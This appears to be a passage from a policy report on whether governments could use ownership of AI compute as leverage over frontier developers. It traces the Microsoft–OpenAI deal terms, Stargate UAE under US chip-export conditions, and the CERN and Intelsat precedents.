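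Two months later the companies dropped the distinction. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, although they ship first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's models, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes as a concession in exchange for ending exclusivity.

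OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 at the same percentage but are now capped at a total that The Information put at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress, so a declaration of AGI would not stop them.

### Why one supplier was not enough

OpenAI's growth made exclusivity a problem for both companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet was 17 times larger at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2023, when it had about 103,000 H100-equivalents. Its power capacity grew by 1.3 GW in 2025, which would take $40–50 billion of data centers at the construction costs given earlier. As the exclusive supplier, Microsoft would have had to pay for all of that or hold back a company in which it owned a large stake.

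Other suppliers were willing to take the orders. The table converts the largest deals into H100-equivalents, using an assumed price of $2 per H100-equivalent per hour for contracts measured in money and 0.7–1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt for contracts measured in power. It spreads the spending in the money contracts evenly over eight years, the period Altman has used for OpenAI's total commitments.

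| Supplier | Size of the commitment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | 2.1 million |
| Microsoft | $250 billion, on top of earlier contracts | 1.8 million |
| Amazon | $38 billion, then another $100 billion over eight years | 1.0 million |
| Amazon's Trainium chips, probably part of the same spending | 2 GW | 1.4–2.4 million |
| AMD | 6 GW of GPUs | 4.2–7.2 million |

The Oracle figure comes from The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*, the Amazon contracts from Index.vn, the Trainium capacity from OpenAI (2026), and the AMD deal from Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that advised OpenAI on it. OpenAI also rents compute from CoreWeave. The two rows for Amazon don't match, which suggests that the compute figures converted from money are too low, as they would be if compute gets cheaper over eight years. Amazon also agreed to invest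 up to $50 billion in OpenAI, nearly four times what Microsoft had invested by 2023.

In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and the new $250 billion Azure contract was less than a fifth of that. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a spending target of about $600 billion by 2030, but a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Some of the increase may come from a broader definition. Under either figure, the Azure contract would be a minority of the spending.

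OpenAI also wanted access to customers of other cloud providers. Companies that keep their data with Amazon often prefer to buy AI there too. In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among businesses.

Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier, but OpenAI is still its best customer. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI, including revenue share, in the year to June 2026, according to its annual filing (Prior, 2026). *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it booked another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of its revenue. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Even if 25% of Microsoft's $10 billion was revenue share, the remaining $7.5 billion would equal about 60% of OpenAI's average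 quarterly compute spending.

Epoch AI's site estimates also show Microsoft well ahead. By the middle of 2026, four Microsoft sites that OpenAI uses had a total of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, though Microsoft uses some of this itself. Oracle's site in Abilene reached about 1 million in November. Microsoft is therefore still OpenAI's main supplier. It could survive losing OpenAI more easily than SpaceX could survive losing Anthropic, which brings in about a third of SpaceX's revenue. But if Microsoft threatened to cut OpenAI off now, OpenAI could plan a move to several other companies already building for it.

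### What came from compute and what came from money

Microsoft supplied compute and capital together, so no one can say exactly which secured each of its rights. What happened to those rights after its exclusivity weakened is a useful clue.

| Microsoft's right | How it got it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive supply of compute | Part of the 2019 investment deal | Gone since October 2025 |
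| Exclusive sale of the API | Contract with OpenAI | Gone since April 2026 |
| Licence to the models | Agreements that came with its investments | Runs to 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Contract with OpenAI | Runs to 2030, with a cap |
| Ownership stake | More than $13 billion of investment | About 27% in October 2025 |

Microsoft's restrictions on where OpenAI could buy and sell lasted only until OpenAI had good alternatives and something to offer in exchange. Microsoft's stake, licence and revenue share lasted longer because they don't depend on the company continuing to supply anything. If OpenAI moved every workload to Oracle, Microsoft would still own its shares and could still use the models.

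Compute mattered at the start. In 2019 few companies could offer a small laboratory a supercomputer, and Nadella testified that no one else was willing to fund OpenAI. Microsoft could also bargain with compute when it gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI's $250 billion Azure order was presumably part of what it got in return. But Microsoft exchanged its control over supply for more sales and longer-lasting rights. A public compute provider with no shares in OpenAI and no licence to its technology would have had only its control over supply to bargain with.

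### Safety terms

Microsoft (2019) announced that the new computing platform would "adhere to the two companies' shared principles on ethics and trust", but did not list the principles or say who would check that the platform followed them.

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a more serious arrangement, a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that any model crossing a capability threshold the companies had defined had to be reviewed before its first release or its use in a product. Their teams prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found, including results from adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

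This is close to what governments would want from a developer, and Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to it years before any law required it. But no public document makes the supply of compute conditional on the board's approval, so it is hard to credit Microsoft's leverage for the agreement. OpenAI may have wanted the board as much as Microsoft did.

Microsoft also seems to have been the one that broke the rules. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, published by Madhyamam, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 through its Bing search engine, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The article summarises a New Yorker investigation that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. If the account is right, Microsoft put launching a product ahead of the review. A public owner with no search engine to sell would have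 less reason to skip its own checks.

The only mention of safety in the October 2025 terms is that Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails". Neither company defined the phrase, which seems to limit Microsoft's use of the models rather than OpenAI's development of them. Another term says that if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone has declared it, the models are subject to compute thresholds well above the size of today's largest training systems. This term also restricts Microsoft, probably for commercial reasons.

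One term did cover how OpenAI releases models. OpenAI may publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they "meet requisite capability criteria", but the companies didn't publish the criteria. Microsoft presumably wanted this limit because free models compete with the ones it sells. Still, the clause shows that a developer will accept a supplier's limits on what it releases, and a government could have asked for a similar clause to keep the most dangerous models from being published.

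### Whether a public supplier could have got the same

A government could have made Microsoft's first offer to OpenAI, since the $1 billion invested in 2019 was a modest sum for a state. The $13 billion that Microsoft invested up to 2023 is a little over a third of the €31.5 billion published budget for a European CERN for AI. In exchange, OpenAI agreed to exclusivity, a licence and a revenue share that may still cost it $38 billion. If a public investor had asked for outside testing instead of the revenue share, the deal would have cost OpenAI much less.

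To gain Microsoft's position, a government would have had to choose OpenAI in 2019. Nadella told the court that the investment could just as easily have returned nothing, and a state that backed several laboratories to be safe would have spent more and had less influence over each. European governments would also have faced limits on aid to individual companies, like those that keep them from choosing the winners in the gigafactory tender. A programme that buys computing time from private operators acquires no shares or licences, which were the most durable part of what Microsoft obtained.

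A government that began supplying OpenAI with compute today would be one of several suppliers. Matching the largest private site would take 1.5 million H100-equivalents and cost about $47 billion, and OpenAI already has contracts several times larger with companies that ask for little beyond payment. A government would have a better chance of gaining leverage over a young developer that has talent but no compute. It would need to put its terms in a long contract or attach them to shares, because OpenAI negotiated its way out of most of Microsoft's supply-related restrictions within 15 months of the first change to them.

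### OpenAI on compute owned by governments

OpenAI's statements suggest that it sees states mainly as customers. In June 2025, it promoted "OpenAI for Countries", a programme to help governments build their own AI infrastructure (OpenAI, 2025).

In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a government guarantee to help finance American data centers, then withdrew the suggestion after heavy criticism (Wheeler, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, 2025). On 6 November, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025).

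In the same post, Altman said it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, but that "the upside of that should flow to the government as well", as quoted in Malay Mail's *OpenAI faces scrutiny as Sam Altman defends US$1.4t AI spending plans* (2025). He also favoured a "strategic national reserve of computing power", which CIOL, an Indian technology site, summarises as capacity for strategic uses. He did not offer to rent any of it, but he was answering accusations that OpenAI wanted a bailout, so he had an obvious reason not to present the company as a future customer of the government.

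OpenAI asked for such a reserve again in May 2026, in more detail. In a letter to the leaders of Congress, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff under government control. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency oil stock. His example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers ran OpenAI's o3 model for national security work. The government would own the machines and OpenAI would supply the models. That arrangement gives a government security and independence from commercial clouds, but not control over the compute that OpenAI depends on.

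Even so, OpenAI would probably rent compute from a government on ordinary commercial terms. In the November post Altman complained that compute shortages were forcing OpenAI and its competitors to limit products and delay features, and OpenAI has since bought capacity from almost anyone who could deliver it, including Amazon, a major backer of its rival Anthropic. OpenAI's response to conditions on training or release is much harder to predict, because it has spent the past two years getting rid of milder restrictions. Its dealings with a state-linked owner, at its site in the Gulf, are better evidence of how it would respond than its public statements.

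## Stargate UAE, a state-linked site built for OpenAI

In Abu Dhabi, a company closely tied to the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building a one-gigawatt data center for OpenAI. It is the closest existing example of a government-backed owner renting frontier-scale compute to a leading developer. The UAE is the only state behind it, and no public document suggests that it wants a say in how OpenAI trains or releases its models. But the UAE has to import the chips, which gives the United States a strong position in the deal.

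### G42 and its partners

The site's owner is G42, an AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He also chairs Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) calls G42 "state-run", while The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, says the sheikh controls it. The difference matters little here, since he both directs G42 and advises the state on security.

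G42, which hosts OpenAI's UAE site, also has an American shareholder in Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Hawkins in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*.

In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the UAE attended the unveiling of a 5 GW campus that G42 would build. A week later G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and the network equipment maker Cisco announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster on that campus, according to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025).

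IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that G42 pays for the buildings and that OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips as well. Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion using its standard price per watt. The companies have not published the rent.

### The site in late 2026

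Epoch AI expects the first two buildings, with 200 MW, to hold 253,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, and the full one-gigawatt site to hold about 2.02 million in January 2028.

The December date is a guess. Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from November 2025, shows two half-built structures. Epoch AI estimated when they would open by comparing them with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which is itself more than a year late. On 23 November 2026 it still listed the site's current compute as zero. UAE Preferred, a site that promotes the country, had given the third quarter of 2026 as the opening date, and in September Reuters reported only that the first 200 MW were due this year.

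The projection for 2028 is weaker still. In November 2025 Epoch AI saw no sign of construction beyond the first two buildings, and its median date assumes that work on eight more would start soon afterwards. The remaining 800 MW would hold about 1.77 million H100-equivalents, with 75% more compute per megawatt than the first 200 MW. The projection therefore depends on newer chips, which the American government would have to allow into the UAE.

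In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan for the 5 GW campus, and four of them expected a network of data centers around the country instead. Officials are also considering air defenses and underground buildings. The first gigawatt should go ahead with some added protection, and G42 says work is progressing as planned.

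Dispersing the campus would protect it but make it less useful for very large training runs. The danger also makes the offer less valuable to OpenAI, which now has a good reason to keep other suppliers regardless of its landlord's terms.

### What the UAE and OpenAI got

The UAE wanted access to AI, and prestige. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* said the country would be the first to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the deal would secure ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for the entire population, but in its announcement OpenAI promised only the ability to use its technology. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. The campus also supports the UAE's plan to shift its income from oil toward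 AI.

OpenAI got a government customer and a large site that it didn't have to finance. It also got a source of capital, since the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers.

OpenAI and the UAE have since grown closer. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 covering energy, investment and public services. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing whether to join a $20–30 billion financing round.

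None of the published terms concern how OpenAI trains, tests or releases its models. The UAE may never have asked for such terms, since it had strong reasons to attract American companies rather than put them off.

### What the United States required

The US has restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to the Gulf since 2023, mainly because officials fear that the chips or their output could reach China. G42 promised during the Biden administration to give up its ties with the Chinese company Huawei, which made Microsoft's investment possible. The Trump administration wanted to sell far more chips, on new conditions.

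The UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, about 2.6 times its annual GDP, which Fortune (2025) puts at roughly $540 billion. It also agreed to match its spending at home with investment in the United States, though reports differ on how the match would be calculated. According to Axios, the UAE would invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on the Abu Dhabi project. *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, says it would match the value of the chips it received.

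Stargate UAE would require between $26 billion and $38 billion of matching investment, based on a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, of which about $26 billion is computing equipment. The UAE would own assets in return, but a government in its position needs 70% to 100% more money than the site costs.

The US government also limited who could use and run the chips. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes the campus's compute as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", with checks on every customer. A few weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy chips if an approved American operator ran both the data center and the cloud service using it. The plan was to approve up to 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, with a fifth going to G42.

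The licences came slowly, which frustrated some Emirati officials. The first went to American companies such as Oracle about five months after the announcement, and an official said they followed concrete Emirati plans to invest in the United States. G42 got its own approval in November 2025, for chips with computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The U.S. Department of Commerce made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which its export bureau would monitor, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. In May 2026, almost a year after the unveiling, the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

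G42's licence covers only part of the first 200 MW. If a GB300 is roughly equivalent to a GB200, 35,000 of them come to about 89,000 H100-equivalents, or 177,000 if the licensed units are superchips with two GPUs each. Both totals are below Epoch AI's figure of 253,000. Oracle could supply the difference under its own licence, in which case the UAE would own only part of the compute in its flagship data center.

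The limit on G42's share matters even more for the full gigawatt. With current chips, G42's planned allowance of 100,000 chips would provide 253,000 H100-equivalents a year, so the remaining 1.77 million would take seven years. Newer chips would shorten that considerably, but G42 would probably still need a larger allowance or American companies to bring in some of the hardware.

Jacob Helberg, an American undersecretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to a "common operating picture" that would let American policymakers see that nobody was gaining improper access to its clusters in the UAE. G42 (2025) says that its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, has approval under American rules. Both accounts come from people promoting the deal, and the detailed conditions are secret. Even so, no landlord in the earlier cases is known to have obtained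 this kind of view into someone else's data center. The monitoring covers who uses the chips, but apparently not what they train.

Saudi Arabia accepted much the same arrangement. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state's investment fund, got a licence of the same size on the same day and has publicly promised not to buy from Huawei. Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain plans more than 6 GW of capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 1% of the plan.

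The UAE had some bargaining power of its own. It had money the administration wanted, and David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, argued that refusing the Gulf states would push them towards China. The US at one point planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year, and this grew to 500,000. Some American officials felt the US got too little in return, especially on security. Officials also gave way on chip quality. In early November 2025 Trump said that nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced chips, yet G42's licence that month covered GB300s, Nvidia's best.

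### If the UAE withdrew the capacity

If the UAE threatened to shut OpenAI out of the site to make it delay a model, OpenAI would risk losing the first 200 MW. That capacity would be about 15% of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but only 4–5% of the 5.2–7.0 million H100-equivalents it probably has now. If that estimate is right, its fleet has grown by an average of 290,000–440,000 H100-equivalents a month in 2026, so the loss would equal two and a half to four weeks of growth.

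By 2028 the site would matter more. The table compares it with the other large sites OpenAI uses, in millions of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI provides most of the figures, and the projection for New Mexico comes from its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Microsoft also uses some of the capacity at Goodyear and the two Fairwater sites.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Late 2026 | Latest projection, to the end of 2028 |
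|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Goodyear and Osmium | Microsoft | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | 0 | 4.2 |
| New Mexico | Oracle | 0 | 5.1 |
| Stargate UAE | G42 (likely) | 0–0.25 | 2.0 |

On these projections, Stargate UAE would have about 14% of the compute at the listed sites. Its share of OpenAI's total compute would be smaller, because the table leaves out several other Stargate sites and the capacity OpenAI rents from Amazon, CoreWeave and others.

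Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had planned to expand its Abilene, Texas, site to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took a neighbouring 900 MW site. A tenant can therefore redirect a gigawatt from a state landlord before the buildings exist, but a landlord with power and land can find another tenant, at least in Texas in 2026.

OpenAI would still pay an extra $2.4–3.3 billion a year if it rented the first 200 MW at $2 per H100-equivalent per hour and had to replace that capacity at the $3.10–$3.50 that Anthropic paid SpaceX. By the leverage inequality, it would accept conditions that cost less than that, such as outside testing. But this estimate assumes a low rent that nobody has confirmed and a lasting shortage.

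The UAE would lose more than rent if it carried out the threat. Chips under American licences can go only to tenants that the US government accepts, so G42 couldn't offer them to a Chinese company and might have trouble giving more of them to its own developers. Shutting out the best-known American AI company would also put all later chip shipments and Emirati investments in the United States at risk. The UAE has publicly ruled out playing the United States and China against each other. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying," its ambassador said in May 2026.

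Abu Dhabi can get more influence over OpenAI by investing in it than by hosting its data center. A fund that supplied a few billion dollars in a financing round could ask for a board observer, information rights or limits on how OpenAI uses the cash. These terms would still apply if OpenAI moved to another data center, just as Microsoft kept its stake and licence after its exclusivity ended.

### If the United States withheld chips

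The American government could do much more damage to the project, because almost 90% of the site's planned compute depends on chips that G42 and its partners have yet to install. If the government stopped licensing them, Stargate UAE would remain a medium-sized data center with a large plot left empty. OpenAI would lose its planned expansion there but could move the order to one of its American sites, whereas the UAE would have no comparable supplier.

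Chips already in Abu Dhabi would be safer, since they are unlikely to be physically removed. But under Lutnick's condition, American companies run the data center and the cloud service, and the US government can give those companies orders. It could also stop the sale of spare parts and replacements.

A public owner that must import its AI chips accepts the exporting state's terms before it sets any of its own. Those terms may cover who rents the chips, who operates them and what the owner buys from other countries. The owner can pass the terms on to its tenant, but it can't easily impose conditions that the exporter dislikes.

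### What this means for a pooled facility outside the United States

Governments that pooled money for a site in Europe, or in a group of middle-sized economies, would need far more chips than G42 has received. A site that matched Colossus 2 would use about 580,000 GB200 GPUs, more than the US planned to let into the whole UAE in a year. 3DTested describes an American proposal under which any order above 1,000 GB300s would need pre-authorisation before a licence, and such a site would need several hundred times that number.

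If the US government applied its Gulf terms to Europe, they would conflict with European rules. The EU's gigafactory tender requires European control of operations, whereas Lutnick wanted an American operator. A $47 billion site of Colossus 2's size contains roughly $32 billion of computing equipment, so dollar-for-dollar matching would also require governments to invest another $32–47 billion in the United States.

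Europe would probably get better terms than the UAE. American officials worried about the Gulf states mainly because of their business ties with China, and several European countries are close military allies of the United States. Europe could also withhold ASML's lithography machines, which chipmakers need. But the UAE asked nothing of OpenAI that the American government would mind. A European owner that made OpenAI or Anthropic delay a model would be using American chips to regulate an American company, and the US government could easily object when the next chip licence came up.

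The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the Gulf licences as a regulatory precedent, part of what it calls "compute diplomacy". It is unclear how far the precedent reaches, because the administration negotiated the Gulf deals individually and they depended heavily on personal relationships and on money that few other governments could offer.

Buying all the chips before making any demands would help a public owner only for a while, because without newer ones its site would soon fall far behind the largest private data centers. An exporting state could put pressure on the owner just by taking a long time to license the next generation of chips.

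### Could other chips reduce the dependence?

An exporter would have to offer milder terms to an owner that could get accelerators elsewhere. The UAE had only a poor alternative in 2025. Huawei was offering potential customers a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips, along with remote access to better systems in China, and had won little business. Even if each chip had matched an H100, which it didn't, the offer would have come to about 2% of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW.

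Some American officials took the small offer as a sign that Huawei couldn't compete, while Sacks saw Huawei's presence as a reason to sell faster. Huawei has since released better chips, so the offer is a poor guide to what it could sell abroad now. A larger supply of Chinese chips would give any government more leverage in negotiations with the US, whether or not it bought them.

The UAE had to agree to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, so a pooled facility that installed Chinese accelerators might lose access to American ones. It would then depend on China's export decisions instead of America's. American developers would be unlikely to train their models there, so the owner would lose the tenants it most wanted to influence.

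European chips would avoid both dependencies, but there is little sign that they could fill a frontier-scale site soon, and the EU's tender makes them optional. The gigafactories that open in 2028 will therefore probably run on American accelerators, which would stay in service until 2032 or 2033, given a useful life of four or five years.

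## CERN and Intelsat as precedents for pooled public facilities

Governments have paid together for expensive technical facilities such as CERN and the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which ran the main international satellite network from 1965 until its members privatised it in 2001. Physicists still accept CERN's terms, and governments and telephone companies accepted Intelsat's for about two decades. The size of the facilities explains only a small part of why they accepted them.

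### What CERN costs and who pays

CERN has 25 member states, which will pay 1.23 billion Swiss francs (about $1.5 billion) in 2026, according to its contribution table (CERN, 2026). Germany pays 20.4% of this, the United Kingdom 15.1% and France 13.0%, while Estonia pays 0.17%, or about 2 million francs. The shares have long been based on national income, and the member states revised the formula in December 2025. Ten associate members, such as India and Brazil, add 44 million francs.

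Paying more does not give a state control of CERN. In June 2026, the Finance Committee's vote on CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026) needed a majority of the states voting, and those in favour also had to represent at least 51% of all contributions. Germany, the United Kingdom and France together pay 48.5%, so they could not have carried the vote alone, and they would have fallen just short of blocking it if every other state had voted in favour. The final decision, in CERN's Council, needed only a simple majority of the states voting.

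The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest machine, cost between 4 and 5 billion francs, not counting the detectors. CERN saved money by installing it in a 27-kilometre tunnel it had dug for an earlier collider. The Council approved the project in 1994, and the machine first ran in 2008.

These are small sums by the standards of AI companies. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a year of CERN contributions would buy a data center with about 47,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the compute at Colossus 2. Even the proposed Future Circular Collider, with its 91-kilometre tunnel, would cost about 15 billion francs by CERN's estimate, or roughly 40% of the price of a data center that matched Colossus 2.

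CERN expects most of that money to come from its regular budget, so the new collider would absorb the equivalent of 12 years of contributions. Members can pay for a collider this way because it stays useful for decades. AI chips last four or five years, so governments that spread the cost of a data center over 12 years would have to replace its chips about twice before they finished paying.

### Why physicists accept CERN's terms

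Physicists who want to use CERN's Large Hadron Collider must get committees to approve their experiments and must share the machine. The founding convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results. Hardly anyone objects, partly because the collider has no rival. It has held the record for collision energy since 2009, and its closest competitor, the Tevatron near Chicago, closed in 2011. The United States started building a more powerful machine in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993.

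A weaker collider is usually a poor substitute for a stronger one, because running it for longer won't produce particles that are too heavy for it. Compute is much more flexible, since a developer that loses half its chips can often train the same model in about twice the time or rent the missing half elsewhere. An AI developer's alternative to the public site is therefore useful even when it is much smaller, whereas a physicist's may be useless.

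Physicists also don't sell what they produce. A rule that they must publish their results barely burdens them, since they want to publish anyway. In the leverage inequality, the burden $C$ is close to zero, so they would accept CERN's terms even if its advantage over other machines were modest. For a company whose revenue depends on its latest model, delaying a release or disclosing a method is expensive. Its revenue also helps it pay for an alternative, while physicists can't borrow billions of dollars against future discoveries.

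Finally, a substitute for CERN would take decades to build. The Large Hadron Collider took 14 years from approval to first operation, even though its tunnel already existed. CERN's Council may decide around 2028 on the next collider, which would not run until the 2040s. Companies have built gigawatt data centers in less than four years. The Large Hadron Collider has held the record for collision energy for 17 years, while the record for compute at a single AI site has been doubling every seven months.

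CERN warns in its brochure on the new collider that Europe could lose its leadership in particle physics, and that this might put CERN's future at risk.

CERN's record is weak evidence that a public AI facility could influence frontier developers. CERN sets rules for work on its own machines, and its users mostly agree with those rules. It has never had to make an unwilling user give up something valuable.

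### How Intelsat's members shared control

Intelsat is a closer comparison, because it sold a commercial service. It also began with a government preempting a private company's plans. In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned a global satellite system. American officials expected AT&T to serve mainly rich countries, and they wanted a worldwide system that would win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build such a system with other nations. Telecommunications carriers held half of its shares and the public held the rest.

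This history comes mostly from *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could handle the arrival of very advanced AI. MacAskill and Hadshar report that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated the best deal they could get. In 1964 the European governments signed an interim agreement with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. They received a return on their capital and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data.

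The European governments accepted poor terms partly because the interim agreement promised a renegotiation. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would let Europe bargain harder later. Europe did bargain harder, and the definitive agreement of 1971 was much less favourable to the United States.

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreement, 1971 (in force 1973) |
|---|---|---|
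| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, with a floor of 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Votes for important decisions | The United States plus 12.5%, or 8.5% for some decisions after 60 days | Two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or all governors except three |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT until 1979, then Intelsat's own executive |
| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

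Both agreements tied votes to use. In 1964 the negotiators estimated each country's use from its long-distance telephone traffic, and the United States gained from a rule that also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes between them, which kept the American share above half. (The published figures don't quite fit together: 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%. Other histories give the starting share as 61%, which would leave 50.6%.)

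The United States still could not decide everything alone. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5% of the votes, so the 12.5% requirement meant that it needed some European support. After 60 days of deadlock over matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, it needed only the votes of those three countries.

The 1971 *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, set each member's investment share equal to its share of total use. If a member's voting share exceeded 40%, the other governors divided the excess equally. With 40%, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority, but on a board of 20 governors, 17 could now overrule it whatever their share of the votes.

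Weighting votes by use worked at Intelsat because its owners were also its main customers, through their national telephone companies or ministries. If a public AI facility rented to OpenAI and Anthropic, the same rule would give most of the votes to the companies that the governments hoped to influence, or to the United States on the companies' behalf.

### The duty to consult

In principle, Intelsat's members were building a single global system, but Article XIV of the 1971 agreement allowed exceptions. A member that wanted its own satellites for international public telecommunications had to give Intelsat the relevant information and consult its Assembly before buying or using them. The Assembly, in which every member state had one vote, considered whether the satellites would interfere with Intelsat's radio frequencies and orbits, cause it "significant economic harm", or hinder direct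 links among members. For a purely domestic system, a member had to consult only Intelsat's board, and only about technical compatibility.

The Assembly then had six months to give its findings as recommendations, and Intelsat had no power to punish a member that ignored them. In principle, a country could consult, receive an unfavourable recommendation and launch its satellite anyway, but it needed a rocket capable of launching it, and among the Western countries only the United States had one.

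### What NASA required of Symphonie

Well before the 1971 agreement, the American government had decided to use its rockets to protect Intelsat. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965) barred agencies from helping other countries with communications satellites in ways that would significantly encourage separate systems. It also required countries that received American technology to promise in writing to use it within Intelsat's rules.

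France and West Germany ran into this policy with Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites they agreed in 1967 to build together. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) describes the project as an attempt to catch up with American space technology, win more of Intelsat's contracts and gain political influence. Each satellite could relay two television channels or several hundred telephone calls, compared with 12 television channels for Intelsat's newest model. France wanted to use them for traffic with and within Africa. American officials feared that a subsidised regional system would take customers from Intelsat, which had to cover its own costs.

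The sponsors called Symphonie an experiment, partly to qualify for American help, but French officials indicated that they hoped for an operational system. In October 1968 NASA offered to launch the satellites for a fee if the two sides could agree that they were experimental. The French and German managers took this as a refusal to launch anything they could later run commercially, and chose a European rocket, Europa II, instead.

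American officials also tried to persuade Europe not to build its own rockets. They offered it a part in the programmes after the Apollo moon landings, including the Space Shuttle, and access to American launches if it paid at least 10% of the Shuttle's development cost. That came to about $1 billion over ten years, roughly what the chief European negotiator expected Europe's own launcher to cost.

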